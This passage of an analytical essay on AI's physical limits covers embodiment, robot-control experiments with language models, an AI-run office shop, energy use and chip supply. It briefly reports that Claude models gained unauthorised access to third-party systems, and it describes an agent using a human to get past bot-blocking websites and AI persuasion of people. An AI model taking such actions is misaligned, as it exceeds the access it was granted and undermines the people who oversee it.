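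The assumption of a finite vocabulary is hard to dispute for anything engineers can build, but a finite vocabulary can still be enormous. One gigabyte of memory has 2 to the power of eight billion possible states. Bennett's bound doesn't measure how far below it humans are, so a machine could fall well short of it and still be far more capable than any person.

Bennett also assumes that all tasks are equally likely. *Is Complexity an Illusion?* (Bennett, 2024) defends this on the grounds that the environment is impartial about goals. But an impartial environment doesn't make every goal equally common. The tasks that animals and firms face come from physics, biology and what people will pay for, and most conceivable tasks never come up. His proof depends on the assumption. It concludes that the weakest policy is the best bet because that policy fits the largest number of tasks, and counting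 tasks measures probability only if each is equally likely. The count also depends on how finely the model divides the world into states, so the result may depend on a choice much like that of the reference machine.

Bennett's experimental support is encouraging but narrow. *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (Bennett, 2025) describes binary arithmetic tests in which choosing weak policies over simple ones improved the rate of generalisation by 110 to 500%. The philosophical basis is also disputed. *Pancomputationalism* (2025) argues that describing the universe as a computer is useful as a metaphor but should not be treated as a theory. Bennett needs only a minimal version of the idea, and he accepts that his results are meaningful only if the formalism reflects reality.

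### Theories that count the costs

Almost thirty years before Bennett, Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian included hardware in a less radical way. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), they call a program bounded optimal if it does best on a given machine in a given environment. Its value is V(program, machine, environment), which has the same three ingredients as f3(f2(f1)) but keeps the agent separate from the world.

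Suppose a machine must sort one letter per second. Program P needs a million operations per letter and reads 90% of addresses correctly. Program Q needs four million and reads 99% correctly. P is better on a chip that performs two million operations per second, because Q misses every deadline, but Q is better on a chip that performs five million. We can't usefully say which program is more intelligent without specifying the chip.

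Finding the exact optimum is usually too hard, so Russell and Subramanian also proposed a looser standard. A program meets it if, given a machine faster by some constant factor, it would match the best program on hard enough problems. Theorists can ignore the constant, but if the factor is ten, a company that rents its computers would have to pay for a machine ten times as fast to get that performance.

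Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant describe a different omission in *Embedded Agency* (2019). AIXI is like someone playing a video game, because it acts on its world from outside and can hold every possible version of that world in its head. A real agent is part of its world and made of the same material as everything else in it. It has to reason about a world that is too large to fit in its head and that includes the agent itself. That world can also damage the agent or change how it thinks.

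AIXI can't properly represent the step in which Good's machine designs a better machine, because it considers only computable environments and is itself uncomputable, so it never appears in the environments it considers. An embedded agent that builds a more intelligent successor has to trust a system whose choices it can't fully predict. Demski and Garrabrant treat this as an unsolved problem, but they don't show that it would slow self-improvement, since a careless designer could go ahead without solving it.

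*Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (Fagan, 2026) includes energy use in its definition of intelligence. It measures intelligence as the goal-directed work a system produces per nat of information it irreversibly processes, where a nat is about 1.44 bits. Processing is irreversible when the earlier state can't be recovered from the result, as when a computer overwrites a stored number, and physics sets a minimum amount of energy for this. Fagan calculates the work by comparing what happened with what would have happened if the system had stayed passive. For example, a hiker who watches an avalanche gets no credit for it, but a hiker who starts one by shouting might.

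The measure makes energy and computation comparable across brains and chips, which universal intelligence can't do. Someone still has to decide which effects count as goal-directed. The measure is also a poor guide to total impact because it is a ratio. Suppose one system does 100 joules of useful work with 10 units of information, and another does 10,000 joules with 2,000 units. The first is twice as intelligent by this measure, even though the second does a hundred times as much useful work.

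### What an ideal can tell a forecaster

Physicists have long used ideals that nobody can build. An engine that takes in heat at 800 kelvin and releases it at 300 can convert at most 62.5% of the heat into work. Only an ideal, frictionless engine running infinitely slowly would reach that limit, and it would deliver no power. Engineers still use the limit to rule out some designs and to work out how much room for improvement remains.

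AIXI can play a similar role, and Leike and Hutter allow that it may still serve as a "gold standard" for AI. But it is a much less informative limit. Engineers can calculate the 62.5% limit from two temperatures, whereas nobody can calculate AIXI's score, which would also change with the reference machine. Limits on particular tasks are more useful. In the game with two fair coins, no agent, however intelligent, can win more often on average than by always guessing one, which wins half the time, because it has nothing to learn from.

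AIXI's abilities are a misleading guide to those of real systems. Even if AIXI could master a task, a system with a given number of chips might not be able to do so by 2030. To predict whether it could, a forecaster has to specify the machine and the environment, as Russell and Subramanian did. Not every forecast relies on the ideal. I. J. Good argued for an intelligence explosion decades before anyone described AIXI.

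## Evidence from robots, language models and software agents on the need for a body

A forecaster has to specify how the machine can act, as well as the machine itself and its environment. A chess program only needs some way to report its moves, but a plumber needs hands. The claim that a machine needs a body combines two questions whose answers can differ, whether it needs one to become intelligent and whether it needs one to have large effects. A general can win a battle by sending messages from a tent, but he learned about mud and exhaustion through having a body.

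### The case that thinking needs a body

Defenders of embodied cognition hold that thinking depends on the way a body perceives and moves. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made an early version of this argument in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), against AI researchers who tried to write down human knowledge as facts and rules. He argued that people mostly rely on skills they can't state as rules, and that their bodies and needs help determine what is relevant. For example, someone who walks into a kitchen to make tea notices the kettle and ignores the number of floor tiles, without consulting a rule about which facts matter.

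In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), the roboticist Rodney Brooks described robots with no central model of the world. One layer of control kept the robot from hitting things, another made it wander, and a third sent it towards distant places. Brooks thought engineers should start with such abilities because evolution took far longer to produce them than to produce reasoning.

Hans Moravec, another roboticist, had pointed out in *Mind Children* (1988) that computers could match adults at draughts or on intelligence tests but could not match a one-year-old at seeing and moving around. People now call this pattern Moravec's paradox. He argued that seeing and moving evolved over hundreds of millions of years, so they feel effortless even though they are very complicated, while abstract reasoning is recent and seems hard partly because people aren't very good at it. If Moravec was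 right, a machine's exam results are a poor guide to how well it can do physical tasks such as loading a dishwasher.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell later applied these ideas to forecasts in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), which lists four fallacies behind overconfident predictions. One is the belief that intelligence is all in the brain. In her view, forecasters commit this fallacy when they estimate the brain's computing capacity and expect human-level AI once computers match it. She also doubts that anyone could build a superintelligence that reasons without humanlike emotions or biases, because she sees nothing in psychology or neuroscience to suggest that reason can be separated from them.

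The AI researcher François Chollet argued in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017) that intelligence is always tied to a situation. He doubted that a new human brain in the body of an octopus on the sea floor would survive for more than a few days. He concluded that improving a brain without changing its body or surroundings would achieve much less than believers in an intelligence explosion suppose. But Chollet also argued that most human intelligence is outside the brain, in language, books, tools and institutions. This claim makes a body look less necessary, since a machine can read books without one.

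Pezzulo and Levin (2026), in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, describe tadpoles whose eyes experimenters had moved to their tails. The eyes connected to the spinal cord instead of the brain, yet the tadpoles could still learn from what they saw. Pezzulo and Levin want AI designers to borrow five principles from living things, including the use of physical constraints to make problems easier. In walking, for example, gravity helps swing each leg forward. They present these principles as a promising way to build flexible machines, but do not show that it is the only way. The tadpoles also suggest that intelligence can adapt to large changes in the body.

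Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, makes the stronger claim that scaling up today's systems cannot by itself produce general intelligence. One of Bakshi's 23 requirements is that a system's symbols must connect to something beyond other symbols. Bakshi acknowledges that humans are the only known example of general intelligence, and tries to separate what any such intelligence needs from what humans happen to have. This is very difficult with one example, because the traits all humans share are present in every known case of general intelligence, whether or not intelligence requires them.

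### What text can teach about the world

The need for symbols to connect to something is usually called the symbol grounding problem, a name the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad gave it in 1990. Someone who tried to learn Chinese from a Chinese-only dictionary would go from one unknown word to another without finding out what any of them meant. A language model, which is trained to predict the next piece of a text, seems to be in the same position.

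Language models learn a surprising amount about the physical world from text. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2024), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark gave a model the names of places and found that a simple formula could recover each place's approximate latitude and longitude from the model's internal activity, although nobody had trained it to make a map. A text about a drive from Lyon to Geneva contains some information about where the two cities are, and enough such texts narrow down their locations.

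Language models have no bodies, but they learn from text written by people who do. A description of how to carry a full cup upstairs, for example, records what the writer learned by carrying one. Language models therefore show that a system can learn a great deal without a body of its own, but not whether it could do so if nobody had ever had a body. The forecasts depend only on the first point. Dreyfus's objection to written rules also applies poorly to these models, because they learn from examples, and much of what they learn is no easier to state as rules than human skill is.

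Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, try to show that a body is unnecessary in principle. They define embodiment as spatial presence in the physical world, and grounding as whatever gives symbols a consistent meaning tied to a reality outside the symbols. They then treat intelligence as the possession of four properties:

1. **Motivation.** An agent has to rank some states above others. Feedback from a digital environment can supply the ranking.
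2. **Prediction.** Language models already predict text extremely well, and Ma and Narayanan think this does not even require grounding.
3. **Understanding of causes.** An agent has to act and see what changes. It can do this in any environment with consistent rules, including software.
4. **Learning from experience.** Programs have reached superhuman levels at chess and Go by playing, without touching a board.

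Since none of the four requires a body, they conclude that intelligence doesn't either. The argument depends heavily on what is on the list. They accept that physical intuition may need a body, but say intelligence doesn't need physical intuition. A critic who thinks that knowing how a stack of plates will fall is part of intelligence will reject the definition, and the two sides will then be disagreeing about what "intelligence" means.

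The main example is an agent that has to make a certain amount of money in a fixed time. It sells code fixes and small software tools, tracks which of them earn the most, and does more of those. The agent has no body of its own, but it has the use of a cooperative human's. The human transfers money, verifies the agent's identity and gets it past websites that block bots.

Ma and Narayanan assume in a footnote that computation and energy are so abundant that running the agent costs essentially nothing, which sets aside the limits that the resource claim is about. In practice, an agent that earns five dollars for a code fix but uses eight dollars of computing would lose money on every sale. Ma and Narayanan also concede that artificial intelligence will probably arise first in embodied systems, because a rich and consistent digital environment is hard to build. So even if they are right that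 a body is unnecessary, using one could still be the quicker route to artificial intelligence.

### Language models in control of robots

If a model learned everything that matters from text, it should be able to operate a robot once connected to one. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested this at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The study gave several companies' models control of a robotic arm, a four-legged robot and a humanoid, mostly in simulation. In some tests, the model chose each movement itself or wrote a program to do so. In others, it gave general commands such as "walk forward" to a "pretrained policy", a separate neural network that had already learned to turn them into coordinated movements.

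| What the model controlled | Task | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Each movement of an arm's gripper | Kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on the stove | 5.5% success |
| The joints of a four-legged robot, through a program | Staying balanced | Nearly two seconds |
| The joints of a humanoid | Standing up after a collapse | No success in any trial |
| Walking commands to a pretrained policy | Eleven navigation and spatial tasks | 54 out of 100 |
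| Walking commands to a real four-legged robot | One lap of an office corridor | No success by any model |

Even these results overstate the models' ability to control joints directly in real time, because the researchers paused the simulator while each model worked out its next command. The environments in Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence also stay paused until the agent acts. A real robot would need about 83 commands per second, but the models could produce only one every few seconds, so they would have to become 200 to 400 times as fast to keep up. The delay matters much less for a stationary arm.

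Many of the failures were mistakes about where things were. One model treated a bin to the left of a crosshair on its camera image as out of the way, but the bin was directly in front of the robot, which caught a leg in it and dragged it for a couple of metres. Another model headed for a glass door that reflected its target. Simple aids helped a lot. A compass reading improved navigation in every configuration that Berman and colleagues tried, and a cursor that reported the distance to a chosen point raised the best model's success from 6% to 32% on ten kitchen tasks.

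Berman and colleagues also paired the language models with MolmoAct, a pretrained policy that turns camera images and an instruction directly into arm movements. On familiar kitchen tasks, MolmoAct did worse under the supervision of any of the language models than it did alone, often because the supervisor overrode good suggestions. On three new tasks that MolmoAct could never complete alone, some of the newer language models succeeded a few times, and the strongest solved a significant portion. This is roughly what Moravec would have expected. The skill of moving an arm came from data on arm movements, and general knowledge helped when the task was unfamiliar.

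The study had no human baseline, but Butter-Bench, which the testing company Andon Labs published in 2025, did. It tested whether language models could run a simple household robot on errands such as delivering butter. The best model scored 40%, while people averaged 95%. Those models are now a year old, so the gap may have narrowed.

### A robot dog and a drone

Models look much better when the difficult part of a robotics task is the software. In August 2025, Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) split eight employees, none of them robotics experts, into two teams of four and asked each to program a robot dog to fetch a beach ball. The team with access to Claude completed seven of eight tasks, and the other team completed six. On the tasks both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Its biggest advantage was in connecting a laptop to the robot and its sensors. The other team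 dismissed the easiest method after reading incorrect claims online, and the organisers eventually gave it a hint.

At the time, Claude could not do the tasks alone and got stuck on the connection. Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in *Project Fetch*, repeated the experiment with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7. A researcher plugged in the laptop, entered the initial prompt and approved commands, but gave no other help. Opus 4.7 took 9 minutes and 35 seconds to do the four tasks that both human teams had finished, compared with 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 minutes for the team without it.

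The model still failed to fetch the ball. It could get the robot into position and knock the ball towards the starting point, but it controlled the ball too poorly to bring it back. People using a handheld controller had fetched the ball after some practice, by watching it drift and correcting its course. A researcher with more robotics experience also wrote a program that fetched it, so the robot was capable of the task.

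The experiment was very small, with two teams working for one day, and robotics engineers would have been faster than the volunteers. But the change between the two phases is too large to dismiss. In less than a year, a model went from failing at the first step to doing hours of human work in minutes. Ilie and colleagues attribute this to general improvement, since Anthropic had made no concerted effort to train its models for robotics.

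Anthropic's *Project Pilot*, another collaboration with Andon Labs, had similarly mixed results with a drone that had to find a particular person in an office and follow them. Andon Labs split the job into five parts and compared each model with algorithms that its staff had written with the help of coding agents. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched or beat these algorithms at least once on four of the five parts, and its average result did so on three. It never matched the staff's algorithm at building a 3D model of the office from video. When flying the real drone, it followed a person more closely than the staff's algorithm did, but it also flew into a wall that it had mistaken for a doorway.

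The ability to do something once came about six months before the ability to do it consistently. For a forecast, this delay can matter more than the first success. A coding agent that fails one time in five can run its tests and try again, but the same failure rate in drones would leave many of them broken.

Moravec's paradox has therefore narrowed. Models can now do much of the reading and programming that robotics requires faster than non-experts can. They remain poor at fast, continuous control and at keeping track of their position, the abilities Brooks would have told engineers to start with. These weaknesses are evidence against the strong claim that a system loses nothing by having no body. They are weaker evidence that a system needs a body to think, since the same models write working programs for a robot even though they can't control its ball.

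### A shop run by software

An AI system that doesn't control a robot can still ask people to do physical tasks. Anthropic and Andon Labs tested this with Project Vend, in which Claude ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office with a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. Anthropic reported in 2025 that, in the first phase, the model chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over a messaging system. When the fridge needed restocking, the model messaged Andon Labs employees, who came to do it.

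The shop lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, the model replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes at a loss, gave a discount code to anyone who argued for one, and for a while told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist. It once said it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

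Except for the blazer, these mistakes had little to do with lacking a body. The model handled pricing badly, although pricing requires no physical work. It could not stock shelves, but stocking went smoothly because people did it when asked.

In the second phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), newer models ran the shop with better tools, including customer-tracking software and a record of what each item had cost. The business expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. One of the most useful changes was making the model follow a procedure and check prices and delivery times before quoting them. A second AI agent, which Anthropic appointed chief executive, was less useful. It cut discounts by about 80% but tripled refunds, and it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them.

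The shop still needed a lot of human help. People delivered the goods, stocked the shelves, confirmed purchases and stepped in when the models made bad decisions. The agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January until an employee told them that a 1958 law bans such contracts. They also offered someone a security guard job at less than California's minimum wage.

Project Vend tests whether software can act through people under favorable conditions. In the first phase, Andon Labs also played the wholesaler, and the model's emails never reached real suppliers. Everyone involved had agreed to work with the model. Outside the office, a model running a business would have to find willing suppliers and workers and persuade them to trust it.

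### Persuasion and access

Some evidence suggests that persuasion may not be the hard part. *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), a preprint by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Donations are more informative than changes in stated opinion because giving costs the donor something.

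This means that software can move resources in the physical world without a body, by talking to people. The result may not extend to larger requests. Giving to a charity after a conversation takes one small decision, but building a factory on a machine's instructions would require someone to keep cooperating for years while colleagues, banks and inspectors ask questions.

Software can also act without permission. In 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real third-party systems.

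### How long a missing body delays things

How much AI's lack of a body matters depends partly on how much work is physical. An Anthropic study of about 900 American occupations, summarised in El Español's *El muro de los costes* (2026), classifies 46% of working hours as physical and the rest as cognitive or interpersonal. Language models alone could in theory affect about half of all tasks, and adding robots could raise the figure to 81%. The difference is greatest in transport and logistics, where the share rises from less than 15% to about 90%.

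An earlier Anthropic report on the labour market shows a similar divide. The company estimated that language models could in theory take on 94% of tasks in computing and mathematics and 90% in office work. The figure for construction was 16.9%, according to Euronews (2026). Actual use was much lower, even in work that isn't physical. Claude covered only 33% of tasks in computing and mathematics, so something other than the lack of a body must be limiting its use there.

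The robots are more capable than these gaps suggest. El Español reports that today's robots can do 74% of physical work, but they can do about two thirds of that only in places built around them, such as assembly lines. They are also expensive. According to Anthropic's own summary of the study, robots can compete on cost in 0.3% of physical tasks. Dagens PS's *Robotar kan ta över fler arbetsuppgifter* gives the same figure as a share of all working time, and notes that the researchers used Claude to help judge what robots can do. A robot that packs goods by hand costs $45,400 a year, slightly less than the $49,000 an employer pays a person. For welding, cleaning and dishwashing, robots cost 3.8 to almost 6 times as much as people.

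Equipment has become about 3% cheaper each year, and at that rate robots would need 40 years to compete on cost in just 10% of tasks. The estimate is very sensitive to the rate. If wages stay the same, a robot that now costs 3.8 times as much as a worker would match the worker's cost after about 44 years at 3% a year, but after about 13 years at 10%. Better AI might speed up the decline by making one cheap robot useful for many jobs. Robots might also build other robots, which is a separate source of growth in economic models.

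The forty-year estimate is for replacing workers, but software can usually hire them instead. A system with money and a good plan can pay people the normal wage to pack boxes today, as Project Vend did on a tiny scale to get its shelves stocked. It can also hire people to run experiments, although a laboratory with automated equipment needs fewer of them. Until robots become cheap, physical work directed by software can proceed about as fast as people can do it with their existing machines.

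On this evidence, a system can learn a great deal without a body of its own, largely because people with bodies wrote down what they knew. It can also have effects without one, by selling, persuading or breaking into computers. But neither learning nor acting is fully independent of bodies, since models are still clumsy with robots and every physical result requires somebody's labour.

The length of the delay depends on how much of that labour an effect needs. Suppose an AI system designs a much better heat pump. It can send the design to every manufacturer in an afternoon. But in a country with 20 million homes and 10,000 installers who can each fit 50 pumps a year, replacing every heating system would take 40 years. A cleverer system could cut the wait to 20 years by designing a pump that takes half as long to install, or shorten it by helping to train more installers.

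## Measurements of energy, chips and power supply

An AI system that designs heat pumps uses chips and electricity, and engineers can measure how much. Their measurements can show a physical limit, which no amount of money can overcome; a cost, which stops a project only if nobody will pay it; or a delay, which ends if people wait. A forecaster who mistakes a four-year delay for a physical limit will wrongly predict that the project can never happen.

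### The minimum energy of computation

In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that a computer must release some heat whenever it erases information. Suppose it resets a bit to 0 and keeps no record of whether the bit was 0 or 1 before. Two possible states have become one, so the memory is more orderly than it was. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't allow total disorder to fall, so the surroundings must become more disordered, which they do by absorbing heat. The smallest possible amount of heat is Landauer's bound:

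Q = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin), T is the temperature in kelvin, and ln 2 is about 0.69. At room temperature, the bound is about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules per erased bit. Modern computers use about a billion times as much, according to *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (Chattopadhyay, Misra and colleagues, 2025).

Experiments support the bound. *Approaching Landauer's Bound In A Spin-Encoded Quantum Computer* (2023) describes an experiment in which the average heat settled at the bound when the experimenters performed each erasure very slowly. Basile and Proesmans (2024), in *Learning optimal erasure of a Static Random Access Memory*, write that the number of computations per joule has doubled about every 1.6 years for six decades, and that computers would reach the bound by the end of this century at that rate. A billionfold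 improvement would take about 30 doublings, or 48 years. They doubt that computers will ever reach the bound, partly because the fast memory on a chip generally needs constant power even when it is idle.

The bound applies only to steps that lose information. Adding 3 and 4 to get 7 loses information, since 7 could also have come from 2 and 5. A computer that keeps the 3 alongside the 7 can reverse the step, and in principle such a step can use almost no energy. Experimenters have measured reversible operations that release much less heat than the bound. But a computer must eventually clear its memory to reuse it, and practical machines also lose energy in other ways.

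Landauer's bound is a physical limit, but computers are too far from it for it to affect a forecast for 2035. It also limits only the energy used to erase each bit, so a method that solves the same problem in a thousandth of the steps saves energy without bringing the computer any closer to the bound.

### Energy per operation in brains and chips

The brain runs on about 20 watts, which can seem to prove that machines could be far more efficient. Checking this requires an estimate of how much computation the brain does. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, estimates how many floating point operations per second (FLOP/s) would be enough to perform tasks as well as a brain. A floating point operation is a calculation such as adding or multiplying two numbers.

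His main method multiplies the number of neurons, about 10^11, by the operations needed to imitate each one. The answer depends enormously on how much detail matters:

- If a neuron does something as simple as a unit in an artificial network, 100 times a second, the total is about 10^13 FLOP/s.
- A model that reproduces a neuron's firing patterns takes 13 operations per millisecond, which gives about 10^15.
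- The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which describes the electrical currents across a neuron's membrane, takes 1,200 operations per millisecond and gives about 10^17.
- A neural network that imitates one very detailed simulated neuron takes about ten million operations per millisecond, which gives 10^21.

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the human brain's task performance, and puts the probability that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is required at less than 10%. The upper figure is close to a physical limit, since the brain's 20 watts can power at most about 7 × 10^21 bit erasures per second.

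Rubin is the newest generation of NVIDIA's graphics processing units (GPUs), which do most of the world's AI computing. NVIDIA's specifications describe a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 Rubin GPUs and a peak of 1.6 × 10^20 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. Dividing 10^8 watts by 1.6 × 10^20 FLOP/s gives about 0.6 picojoules (0.6 × 10^−12 joules) per operation.

| System | Operations per second | Power | Energy per operation |
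|---|---|---|---|
| Brain, low estimate | 10^13 | 20 W | 2 pJ |
| Brain, middle estimate | 10^15 | 20 W | 0.02 pJ |
| Brain, high estimate | 10^17 | 20 W | 0.0002 pJ |
| Rubin data centre, 16-bit | 1.6 × 10^20 | 100 MW | 0.6 pJ |
| Rubin data centre, 4-bit training | 1.4 × 10^21 | 100 MW | 0.07 pJ |

On the low estimate, the chips are already about three times as efficient as a brain. On the middle estimate, the brain is about 30 times as efficient as the chips, and on the high estimate about 3,000 times. In his slides *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI* (2026), the Stanford computer scientist John Hennessy puts the energy use of a data centre at 1,000 to 10,000 times the brain's, which is near the high estimate.

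The brain figures are very uncertain. Carlsmith, who isn't a neuroscientist, calls them back-of-the-envelope calculations and suspects that the experts who spoke to him leaned towards low numbers. He adds that the brain's way of doing a task may not be the most efficient.

The uncertainty matters for a forecast. Suppose the Rubin data centre achieves a fifth of its peak speed and pays ten cents per kilowatt-hour. If matching a brain takes 10^15 FLOP/s, the site could run 32,000 brain equivalents, each on about 3 kilowatts, for 31 cents of electricity an hour. If it takes 10^17, the site could run 320 at about $31 an hour each. Either way, electricity is a cost that many employers would gladly pay. At 10^21, a single brain equivalent would need about 3 gigawatts, and nobody would run one to do a person's job. (Thagard's half a gigawatt for a brain-sized network falls between the last two cases.)

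These numbers are for running a system and are little help in predicting when somebody will build it. In 2020, the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku could perform 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, above the range Carlsmith found most plausible, but nobody had the right program to run on it. Finding such a program takes far more computing than using it. Training one image classifier that Carlsmith mentions took about a billion times as many operations as using it to classify a picture.

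### Dettmers's argument that hardware has peaked

Carlsmith's estimates assume that a computer has enough memory and can move data quickly enough. Dettmers thinks computers are running out of room to improve in these areas. Smaller transistors reduce the resources needed for arithmetic, but the resources needed to move a number to where it is used grow with the square of the distance. Chips therefore have several caches, or stores of nearby data, and the bigger ones are slower. In his account, most of a modern chip's area is memory.

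Figures in Hennessy's slides, which date from 2016, show how large the difference is:

| Step | Energy |
|---|---|
| Add two 8-bit numbers | 0.03 pJ |
| Multiply two 16-bit numbers | 1.1 pJ |
| Read from the nearest cache | 10 pJ |
| Read from the most distant cache | 100 pJ |
| Read from a separate memory chip | 1,300–2,600 pJ |

Fetching a number from a separate memory chip uses over a thousand times as much energy as multiplying it. A chip can still be efficient if it uses each number many times. Multiplying two grids of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers, for example, takes a billion multiplications but only two million inputs, because each input is used in a thousand multiplications. But between the second and seventh generations of Google's AI chips, peak arithmetic speed rose 50-fold while memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory, rose only 12-fold. Programs therefore have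 to do about four times as much arithmetic with each number they fetch to use the newer chip's full speed.

Second, Dettmers argues that linear progress needs exponentially growing resources, because resources gathered in one place interfere with each other and new ideas in a mature field mostly refine old ones.

The third step is that better GPUs no longer supply those resources. Dettmers says their performance per cost peaked around 2018, and that later gains came from features that engineers can add only once. The main example is lower precision. A chip can do more operations per second if each number has 8 bits instead of 16, and more again with 4, but very little can be cut after that. He expected the remaining gains, from better design of whole racks of chips, to run out in 2026 or 2027. In December 2025 he concluded that AI had "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling left", because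 further improvements would become physically infeasible.

The first two steps explain why progress gets harder, but the date comes entirely from the third. Even if he is right about the third, exponentially rising costs would stop progress when investors ran out of money or patience, probably long before physical limits did.

### Fu's reply

Dan Fu, a computer scientist at the University of California San Diego, replied a week later. He also works for Together AI, which sells computing for AI. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his argument that developers use only about 20% of their chips' peak arithmetic speed in leading training runs, and often less than 10% when running finished models. Better software, with chips and programs designed for each other, could recover much of the rest. Fu also called models a "lagging indicator" because those of late 2025 had been trained on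 older hardware. Nobody had yet seen what clusters of 100,000 or more of the latest GPUs could produce.

Fu's figures and Dettmers's are compatible. Chips often sit idle waiting for data, as Dettmers would predict. Fu and Dettmers disagree about how much of that waiting engineers can remove. *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, supports Fu's view at least on the size of the waste, and says that most of the compute in current forecasting models goes unused.

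But gains from higher utilisation stop at 100%. Going from 20% to 40% doubles the useful work, and going from 20% to 100% would multiply it by five. If the compute for training grows fourfold each year, a doubling covers six months of growth and a fivefold gain about fourteen months. There is more room for improvement when running models, where going from 5% to 50% would be a tenfold gain. In Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, Patel, who founded the chip research firm, argues that improving the model, the low-level software and the chip together can turn several separate doublings into a hundredfold gain. That takes about seven doublings, and Dettmers would object that related improvements rarely multiply so neatly.

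Dettmers and Fu discussed their essays together in January 2026. According to the notes for The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), Dettmers again stressed memory movement and Fu again stressed unused capacity. But both thought AI's impact would come from usefulness and diffusion, and both recommended AI agents, which Fu said could now help even with writing the low-level programs that run on GPUs. So someone who expects hardware to stall can still expect large effects from existing AI.

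### Dettmers's forecast in 2026

The claim that performance per cost peaked around 2018 fails a rough check. Carlsmith priced the V100, which NVIDIA introduced in 2017, at about $10,000 for 10^14 FLOP/s. A Rubin GPU reaches 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s at the same 16-bit precision, so performance per dollar would be unchanged only if it cost $400,000. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that a gigawatt of AI data centre costs $50 billion to $60 billion. With 40,000 GPUs per 100 megawatts, that is at most $150,000 per GPU, including the building.

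Dettmers's account of where the latest gains came from is better supported. Nvidia's Rubin trains models 3.5 times as fast as Blackwell, the previous generation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES*, but that figure is for 4-bit numbers. At 16 bits, Rubin is only about 1.6 times as fast as Blackwell, which runs at roughly 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s. Nvidia also advertises a fivefold gain for running models. Lockwood, an engineer who documents supercomputer hardware on his website, assumes that this figure relies on sparsity, which means it includes operations the chip skips because they involve zeros.

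Other gains come from the design of the whole system. NVIDIA says it treats the data centre, instead of a single server, as the unit of compute. PNY, which sells NVIDIA's products, claims in a datasheet that Rubin produces ten times as much text per megawatt as Blackwell on one large model and needs a quarter as many GPUs for one training run. These are sellers' figures, and Rubin systems began shipping only in August 2026, according to HotHardware, so independent measurements may show smaller gains. If the figures are even roughly right, rack-level design was still producing large gains in the year when Dettmers thought they might run out.

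The models kept improving as well. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, and in September 2026 the best score was rising by about 14 points a year, the same rate as in the previous two years. This is some evidence against the plateau Dettmers thought he saw at the end of 2025. It doesn't refute his account of hardware, because better training methods could have produced the gains, and his two years don't end until December 2027.

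### Electricity, money and memory

Hennessy estimates that demand for training compute grows about fourfold a year, roughly twice the growth rate of GPU performance. Developers make up the difference with more chips and longer training runs, both of which use more electricity.

In September 2026, Epoch AI ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest operating AI data centre, at about 946 megawatts, enough to power 47 million human brains. If the largest site's power demand doubled every year, it would reach about 30 gigawatts in 2031, roughly the average electricity demand of Great Britain. This is physically possible, but people would first have to build the power stations.

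Data centres use a small share of the world's electricity. The International Energy Agency (IEA), in *Energy and AI* (2025), estimated that they used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of the world total, and projected about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, or slightly less than 3%. The world will have enough electricity, but a developer needs hundreds of megawatts in one place and usually wants them soon.

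The main obstacle in power supply is delay. According to the IEA, a company can have a data centre running in two to three years, while a new transmission line takes four to eight years in advanced economies. The agency thought a fifth of planned projects could be late as a result. By late 2025, companies had asked to connect more than 200 gigawatts of large new users to the Texas grid, whose record peak demand was about 85 gigawatts. Many of these requests are speculative, since a developer may apply in several places and build in one, but the grid operator has to study them before it knows which are serious. Developers can sometimes avoid part of the delay by paying for their own generation, as xAI did when it brought in gas turbines to power its first Colossus site in Memphis.

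Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, 77% more than the year before, according to a Financial Times count that Tom's Hardware reported. Another four years of growth at that rate would bring the annual total to about $7 trillion, more than a fifth of what the American economy now produces in a year. Growth in spending will almost certainly slow before then unless AI makes the economy much larger. This limit on what investors can afford is probably the best version of Dettmers's warning.

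Memory chips are scarce too. In October 2025, the Korean manufacturer SK Hynix said that it had already sold all the memory it would make in 2026. In December, Micron, an American competitor, announced that it would stop selling memory to consumers to supply data centres instead. Such a shortage raises prices immediately and lasts until manufacturers finish new factories. Dettmers argues, without much evidence, that even a superintelligence would not speed up the development, manufacturing and testing of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use. A better designer might need fewer failed prototypes, but would still have to wait for the factory to make each one.

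### Falling prices and rising costs

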